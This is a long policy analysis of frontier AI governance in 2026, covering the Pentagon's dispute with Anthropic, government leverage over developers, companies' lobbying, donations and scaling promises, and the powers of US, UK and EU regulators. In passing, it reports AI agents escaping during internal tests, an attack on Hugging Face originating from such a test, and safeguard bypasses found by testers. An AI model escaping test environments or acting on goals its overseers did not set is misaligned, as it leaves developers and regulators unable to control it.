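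One American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Nobody has publicly established whether Maven suggested the school as a target, or whether Claude contributed.

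*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His claim not to know is believable, because Anthropic can't see the department's prompts. But it is a serious problem for any company that wants to act as a guardian, because Anthropic might never have found out if the department had broken one of the two limits.

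It was also risky for a developer to ask how the military used its technology. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about how those forces had used its technology. Anthropic later suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic. A supplier can't enforce a limit if it can't see how the military uses its product and looks disloyal when it asks.

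### The government's other tools

The sanctions against Anthropic were only some of the tools that an American government has for putting pressure on a developer.

| Tool | What it lets the government do | How the government has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Choose suppliers and contract terms | Demanded "any lawful use" in AI contracts |
| Supply-chain designation | Exclude a company from sensitive systems, even as a subcontractor | Used against Anthropic under two laws |
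| Defense Production Act | Demand information and put its own orders first | Used for safety reporting in 2023; threatened against Anthropic |
| Export licences | Block sales of technology abroad | Used for chips; a rule for AI models never took effect |
| Security clearances | Decide who can do classified work | Granted one to Anthropic |
| Nationalisation | Take over a company | Not used against a frontier developer |

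Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided what the Act allows the government to require in such a case. The Act clearly lets a president put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. It is much less clear whether it could make Anthropic train or supply a version of Claude that the company refuses to sell to anyone.

A government could put heavy pressure on a company with many foreign customers by withholding export licences. Biden's cancelled diffusion framework would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. A security clearance is easier to use as leverage, because no company can do classified work without one. The designation made Anthropic's clearance nearly useless at the Pentagon, whether or not anyone revoked it.

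Officials can also act without a clear legal power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly warned officials of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. The government may have been right about the danger, but nobody could say which official had the authority to decide. A company given such an improvised order can hardly know whether it can refuse.

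### From pressure to ownership

An article in the Cairo Review predicts that the government will gradually gain control over developers, a process it calls "soft nationalization". Officials would first learn more about the models through reports and tests, then set conditions on releases and on who can use a model. Later, the armed forces and intelligence agencies would build the models into their work and get priority when computing power is short. The companies would stay in private hands throughout, much as arms manufacturers do, and a full takeover would become likely only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

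The article names four events that could trigger a move towards the later stages: a model becomes dangerous enough to be treated as a weapon, officials learn of a major training run too late, the military becomes dependent on a company's models, or China makes a breakthrough. The Pentagon's use of Claude during the Iran war, after its leaders had decided to get rid of it, suggests that military dependence is already growing.

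Some politicians are considering public ownership of AI developers. In June 2026, Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading developers, and his government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" as a response to superintelligence. But seizing a company would be legally difficult without Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Harry Truman had lacked the authority to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

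Developers have themselves supplied part of the case for state control. When Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, it accepted that some models can't be treated as ordinary products. If a model could disable power grids, it is reasonable to ask why a private company should own it at all. But a government that owned shares in a developer would profit from faster releases, and so have less incentive to delay a dangerous model. A fully nationalised developer could not refuse its government anything, and other countries would trust it even less than they trust Anthropic.

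### How much independence did Anthropic show?

Anthropic's refusal was a credible sign of sincerity. Amodei knew what Hegseth was threatening and refused anyway, though signing would have kept a valuable customer and the president's goodwill. A company interested only in revenue or influence in Washington would probably have found wording that let it sign, as OpenAI did. The refusal also brought the two disputed uses into public view and probably made it harder for OpenAI to keep its first, weaker terms on surveillance.

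However, Anthropic did not stop the government from doing anything. The Pentagon had a replacement within hours, and the armed forces reportedly used Claude in war. Anthropic avoided the worst damage largely because Lin blocked the wider sanctions. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen, but Lin attributed the rise to the protection of her earlier order. A smaller developer with mostly military customers might have closed before any judge could help it.

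The consequences of refusing may matter more to other companies than to Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and a developer considering a refusal must now expect attacks on its civilian business too. The same fear may have been one reason Amodei signed the White House Accord four days after the appeals court ruled against his company.

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to refuse its government, but poor evidence that a refusal can protect anyone, and even weaker evidence of neutrality between states. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and the department's version of the rules allowed cyberattacks on other countries. According to The Cairo Review, reports in June suggested that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Even if Anthropic had won on every point,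 the Chinese and Iranian governments would have been no better protected.

### Who should decide on military use

Many people who dislike Hegseth's methods might still agree that decisions about war belong to an elected government. Americans elected Trump, not Amodei, to command the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks a supplier creates too much uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a product that missions depend on.

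The objection is also practical. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Executives could also veto military operations, as Elon Musk did in 2022 when he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. If only one or two companies made models good enough for war, their executives could have the same kind of power over every country that relied on them.

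Fox News reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied the department had any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. The department could therefore have accepted bans on both without giving up anything it wanted to do, but it objected to a supplier setting them.

This is a good argument for the government's right to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify punishing a company for declining to sell. Lin accepted that right, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easier. The right to decide how to fight a war does not normally include the right to a particular company's product. If national security requires an exception, Congress can create one openly, as it did with the Defense Production Act.

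Limiting a model to "any lawful use" is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department can change this directive without a vote in Congress, so a company that accepts every lawful use of its model in weapons is mostly accepting the department's judgment. The argument from democracy is weaker for surveillance, because a government that used AI to watch its critics could damage the elections that give it its authority.

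Anthropic's reason for refusing to allow autonomous weapons was mainly technical, and it could fade as models improve. An aircraft maker can likewise warn pilots not to fly above a certain height without challenging the air force's authority. The ban on mass surveillance was more of a political judgement, which a company has no special right to make for the country. Congress has that right, and it could write both limits into law. They would then apply to OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic, so a defence secretary could not escape them by changing supplier.

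## Whether the developers' conduct matches their calls

Amodei's refusal to drop his two limits for the Pentagon was good evidence about his motives because he gave up a lot by refusing. Chief executives give up much less when they publish an essay or address the Security Council. But their companies have also lobbied over actual bills, and company leaders have donated to election campaigns. The companies have also promised to stop work under certain conditions and later rewritten some of those promises.

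### How much an act can prove

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would find it too expensive to imitate. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the cost makes. Call a company sincere if it would accept the rules it asks for even when they hurt its business. Suppose a sincere company would publish an appeal for regulation with probability 0.9, and an insincere one, which only wants good publicity, would do so with probability 0.6. Bayes's rule gives the effect of seeing the appeal:

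odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (probability if sincere ÷ probability if insincere)

If a sincere company would make the appeal with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.6, the appeal multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. If a sincere company would delay a profitable model with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.05, a delay multiplies those odds by 10.

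| Belief in sincerity beforehand | After the appeal | After the delay | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 71% | 79% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% | 94% |

The last column multiplies the two effects, which assumes that the two acts are separate evidence. If the company delayed the model mainly to make its appeal more convincing, the result would exaggerate the case for sincerity.

In this example, half of all sincere companies don't delay the model, so failing to delay it is only moderate evidence of insincerity. It multiplies the odds of sincerity by 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53, which would lower the probability from 50 per cent to 34 per cent.

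An act can also be expensive without being a good signal of sincerity. A company might spend a billion dollars on safety because its customers want reliable models, and an insincere company would spend the same amount for the same reason. An act is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that an insincere company would have been less likely to do it.

### When lawmakers offered rules

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The table compares the companies' positions on SB 1047, on the disclosure law California passed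 a year later (SB 53), and on the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Signed |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Signed |
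| Meta | Opposed it | Did not endorse it before it passed | Refused to sign |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Took no prominent position | Signed the safety chapter only |

In December 2026 Amodei gave his account of SB 1047, which the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻 reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He thought the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral. So he wrote several alternative designs for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, drafted most of Anthropic's letter to the legislature and called the governor.

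The legislature then removed a planned state regulator and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurs, as Anthropic had asked. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. An insincere company could have asked for these changes to weaken a bill it expected to pass, but it would have been easier to oppose the bill alongside Google, Meta and OpenAI. The episode is moderate evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company has since moved a long way from this position, and Amodei now wants officials to be able to block a model before it does harm.

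Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was less ambiguous. Amodei says the company wanted a stronger version than the one that passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects for reporting dangers.

OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had joined certain federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules. While the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group that supported the bill, and demanded documents about it. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was funding its critics. Calvin said Musk wasn't. OpenAI may have suspected Musk, but that doesn't explain why it needed Calvin's documents about the bill.

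Neither company's conduct has always matched its calls for regulation. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act, another law for frontier developers, as too broad and too hard on smaller companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the narrower version that the governor signed in December 2025. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that systems like GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. This became public in June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. Signing the later European code was weak evidence of any company's support for regulation, since signatories could expect an easier relationship with a regulator they had to deal with anyway.

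The gap between the companies has since widened. According to 华尔街见闻, Amodei says that Anthropic later sought laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months and has put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports. This is awkward for OpenAI, whose own policy proposal asks states to require independent audits.

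### The bill that Amodei had not read

In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The draft was better evidence of Anthropic's conduct than an essay, because the company had not written it to impress the public. Safety campaigners thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and one described feeling "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

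The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin thought its wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models, while setting an enormously high bar for the federal government to block them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

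Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that Congress had asked to see the company's published ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that lawmakers treat a draft bill as a statement of what its author is asking for. If Anthropic's first offer already contained the compromises, Congress would probably bargain it down further.

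Anthropic promised a revision, and in November Amodei publicly opposed broad preemption. The next month he took responsibility for the draft and admitted that its preemption clause was too broad. He also said that he had never read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. He said that for a real bill he would read every word twice and spend weeks in Washington.

Amodei's explanation is believable, and the reversal was quick. But the mistake happened to favour Anthropic, and the public learned of it only through a leak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, had prompted Amodei's post by arguing that Anthropic talks sensibly about legislation but must now be judged by its actions. Amodei promised to campaign personally for strong state and federal laws over the next few months.

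### Money for and against regulation

Super PAC spending is a second measure of what AI leaders want. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks.

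| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Money it says it raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections); Amodei ($1 million) |
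| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The fundraising totals are the networks' own figures, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Citation Needed, which tracks election filings, counts only $80.8 million in donations to Leading the Future and two of its affiliates. Another affiliate doesn't have to disclose its donors.

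Bores, a New York state legislator who had helped write the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the fight over him, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat didn't show that voters disliked regulation. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then the industry's reputation was so poor that the networks had largely avoided competitive races in the general election.

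Brockman's donations are some of the strongest evidence against OpenAI's sincerity. In November 2026 he and Altman asked for limits on superintelligence, but earlier that year a network he helped fund had tried to end the congressional career of a man who had written a much milder law. If a sincere president of OpenAI were only a quarter as likely as an insincere one to give this money, the donations would multiply the odds of sincerity by 0.25. Combined with the appeal's factor of 1.5, that would leave the odds at just over a third of their starting value.

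Brockman has several possible excuses. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and a person can consistently want strict national limits while disliking state laws. He may also have changed his mind after the attack on Hugging Face in July. But Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. If he has changed his mind, he could say publicly that he doesn't want the money spent against people who write safety laws.

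Anthropic's donations are weaker evidence than they first appeared that its conduct matches its calls. When it gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, most observers expected the money to pay for campaign advertisements. An Anthropic spokesperson later said that the company had barred its use in federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. When Anthropic doubled its total to $40 million in July, it attached a similar condition that also covered state and local elections (Anthropic, 2026). The money can still pay for public education about AI, so other donors can concentrate on campaigns. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Amodei's own $1 million had no such restriction.

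This spending supports the laws that Anthropic publicly asks for, so the company is at least consistent. That consistency doesn't rule out self-interest, because a company that expected to profit from regulation would fund the same network. Meta's spending also matches Zuckerberg's public position. The company started two super PACs of its own and funded a group whose advertisements presented AI regulation as a gift to China.

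### Promises to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI also signed the pledge that Zhipu joined at the Seoul summit in 2024. The 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and "not to develop or deploy a model at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. As written, this was close to the conditional halt that Amodei now wants Congress to impose.

xAI was late even with the easy part, publishing a framework. It had only a draft by the February 2025 deadline, missed its own deadline for finishing it, and released a final version in August. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British legislators later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. No company was penalized, because the agreement included no penalties.

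Developers also added escape clauses to their frameworks. Google said in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even so, the clause would let one reckless company lower the standard for the rest.

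OpenAI had already failed to keep a promise it made in July 2023, to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI much smarter than people. The team responsible broke up in May 2024 after its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised share. This failure matters because OpenAI's November memo also lets companies decide whether their own safeguards are good enough.

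Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop, and then withdrew it. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models by level of danger and set the safeguards each level needed. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. Some employees had told outsiders that the policy was binding.

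Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the automatic pause. It took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Anthropic thus gave up one of its best-known limits on itself while refusing to give up two limits on the Pentagon. Semafor reported that one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

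In place of the pause, Anthropic promised regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public plan for improving safety. It also kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

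Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, although he would rather see it break them openly now than silently later. The openness deserves some credit, and a sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma might also conclude that stopping alone would achieve nothing. But competitors were always likely to be "blazing ahead" when the promise mattered most, and a promise that ends when competitors speed up gives the public very little protection. Amodei would probably agree, since he makes the same argument for a law.

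### What Anthropic has done since September

Anthropic's record since its call for pacing is better. By the end of November, Amodei had reported that the company was working with the embedded evaluators it had promised. But it had also kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute.

The most expensive step is a delay in training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to safety and security projects, after moving dozens earlier. It held back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that catch misuse, and limited internal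 use of one model until after further testing.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up about half of it. An insincere company would be reluctant to give up that much, though three details make the delay a smaller sacrifice. Smaller research projects are continuing and will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so customers may not have noticed a slowdown. And Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company's stock market debut, too late for the news to reduce what Anthropic received for its shares. The debut raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

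Outsiders also can't tell what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and need its computers for the next stage of their training. The figures Kaplan published four days later included a powerful unreleased model from November, which fits this suggestion but doesn't confirm it. Another reader argued that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish its original training schedule.

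Acting alone, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants required by law. One would expect this from a company that wants to slow down but fears losing its place. It also suggests that the public would get little if Congress relied on companies to act voluntarily.

### Two lists about one company

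Calvin and Amodei argued over Anthropic's whole record in October. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin listed nine things that seemed inconsistent with the company's call for caution. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, where Claude already led 26 per cent of development tasks. He also criticised Anthropic's supplementary safety framework, which had no binding rules on models used inside the company.

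The most troubling item was a letter to Congress in which Anthropic wrote that the summer's hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, not as evidence that Claude had the wrong goals. It later retreated from this claim. Lawmakers depend on developers for the facts about such incidents, and a developer that wanted more regulation had given them a reassuring explanation it couldn't defend.

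Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better. He described the computing deals and the research spending as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and said the changes to the frameworks gave the company flexibility it needed. He replied with his own list of safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's list. His examples included support for SB 53, strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos, the fight with the Pentagon and a gift of 5 per cent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

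Some items on Amodei's list are stronger evidence than others. Export controls prove little because they also suit Anthropic commercially. Strict biological filters are better evidence because they sometimes block legitimate scientists who are paying customers, though they also protect the company from lawsuits and scandal. The fight with the Pentagon is the best evidence, for reasons that are clear from the court record. Calvin's strongest items concern honesty with Congress and rules for internal models, and generosity elsewhere does not make up for shortcomings on either.

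Many people building frontier AI models seem more worried than their employers' conduct suggests. VandeHei and Allen recount an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. These fears make it less likely that the companies' warnings are only marketing. They also raise the question of what happens to employees who press their concerns too hard.

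### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has backed its calls for governance with steps that put it at a disadvantage, such as letting METR's investigators in and publishing its perplexity figures. But its treatment of people inside the company conflicts with those calls. For example, its executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings before the summer's attacks.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they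 feared the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared. A sincere company still needs to protect information that could help someone steal or misuse a model, and it might dismiss people who passed it on carelessly. But the dismissals came less than two months after METR published an embarrassing report on OpenAI, and an insincere company would have had more reason to punish METR's contacts as a warning to others. The dismissals are moderate evidence against OpenAI, and would be stronger evidence if the company refused to let anyone independent review its investigation.

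Some of the damage doesn't depend on who is right. An assessor learns much of what it knows from employees who explain what the documents leave out. If employees think they could lose their jobs over a badly judged conversation, they will say less, and both METR's inspections and Amodei's embedded evaluators will be less useful. SB 53 may not help them, because it protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers, but does not list outside assessors such as METR.

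### Who could hold a company to its word

A sincere chief executive can be replaced or change his mind, so a promise is safer if somebody else can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual corporate structures that are supposed to help hold them to their promises.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public mission against shareholders' profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold stock in the company. Fortune reported from the company's filing for its share sale that the seven co-founders control a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this power if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share. Each founder has promised to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which they can do without losing the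 vote.

This protects Anthropic from the most obvious danger of a share sale. Investors who disliked the training delay could sell their shares and push down the price, but they could not outvote the founders or take over the board. But Anthropic still has to pay its creditors and suppliers. It has agreed to buy $500 billion of computing power, so it needs enormous revenue whoever controls its votes. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion, which is hard to reconcile with a long slowdown.

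The structure is much less useful against the founders. The trust could in principle choose directors who would dismiss Amodei for breaking a promise. Its power has no end date, but the company's rules allow it to be amended. Anthropic's leaders also decide what most of the promises say. When they dropped the pause in February, a member of the board publicly defended the change. A trustee who wanted to hold Anthropic to the old policy could not have done so, because it was no longer in force.

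A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. Under a reorganisation in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but kept the right to appoint and remove the business's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied before the reorganisation went ahead, obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security.

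Public officials have therefore negotiated specific safety terms with OpenAI and can go to court over them, which is not true of Anthropic. But the committee's power over releases might not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test. OpenAI's earlier structure failed the one time its board tried to use its full authority. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the employees, many with valuable shares at stake, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

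The foundation has the same legal right today, but using it would be harder after a share sale. If directors removed a popular chief executive, shares owned by employees, pension funds and the foundation itself could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value. The directors would have to be very sure that he had broken his word, and they would depend on people inside the company to tell them.

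## Which governments can check a frontier developer

A government might be able to hold Altman to his word if OpenAI's directors can't. It would need an office that could find out what a company was doing and make it stop. That office would need legal power, staff and money, technical skill, access to models before their release, and independence from politicians and the industry. No public body that currently oversees the American developers has all of these.

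| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None of its own | None | Can demand information, test, restrict and fine | Can demand reports and sue |
| Staff and budget | Small team; $10 million a year | Over 100 technical staff (2025); about $80 million a year | Over 125 staff (2025); €1 billion for the whole AI Act | Uses existing state offices |
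| Technical skill | Good, but people have left | Strongest | Growing, partly bought in | Little |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for some, disputed for tests | Companies' own summaries |
| Independence | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Free of Washington, close to the industry |

China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, but it mostly tests for forbidden content.

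### The American centre

The US government's testers work in a small division of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AI super PACs spent nearly eight times as much on the 2026 elections.

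In April 2026 the centre hired a director and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of its parent agency has run the centre since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress was asking why. ABC News reports that two former officials described a recent request for the centre to report informally to a White House office.

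CAISI is now closer to the president, which some people think could bring it more money and attention. But his staff could also soften a finding before anyone outside saw it, and Trump has called the threat from AI a hoax. The US road safety agency publishes its crash test results, so anyone can see whether officials have ignored a bad one, which isn't possible with CAISI's unpublished reports.

The centre can't demand a model from a company. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The same month, Mills reports, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models because researchers had found ways around their safeguards. Export officials,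 rather than the testers, therefore have considerable power over releases. But export controls are a clumsy safety tool, since they restrict who abroad can get a model and don't govern how a company runs it at home.

The White House has begun to supervise the September accord. Its new Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. If it checks only that each company has hired an auditor, a company can comply by hiring a weak one.

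### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest record as a tester. Its December 2025 report on AI trends drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute's experts found a general way around the safeguards of every system they attacked, but the time they needed rose from ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. A government that can measure this can tell whether a company's safeguards have improved.

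However, the institute has no legal right to see a model, so Anthropic could withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from it. The British government promised AI regulation but has concentrated on winning American investment and moving closer to the American approach, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. The institute belongs to the ministry responsible for attracting technology companies. In February 2025, ministers announced a partnership with Anthropic the day they changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Even if the testers are honest, they depend on companies' goodwill for access and work for ministers who want those companies to invest.

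### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or have outside experts test it, and make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, which would be about $2 billion for a developer with revenue of $68 billion.

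The Act's strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, so they cover some efficient models that California's threshold would miss. The Commission can also extend these duties to a model below the threshold if it is just as capable.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents, including whether these had affected organisations in the EU. It is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

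Lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

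The Act gives that argument some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing the models, as well as from selling or using them. Its research exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. But the Act's definition of such tests describes deliberate trials, and nobody at OpenAI meant to test its agents on Hugging Face. If the Commission, the regulator with the strongest powers, loses this argument, it will have little authority over the stage at which the accidents happened.

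The EU's AI Office has fewer experts than its powers require. Only some of its staff work on frontier models, and in 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing those models' risks. Chatham House puts the budget for implementing and enforcing the AI Act at €1 billion, but that also has to fund work on the other products the Act covers, such as hiring software and medical devices.

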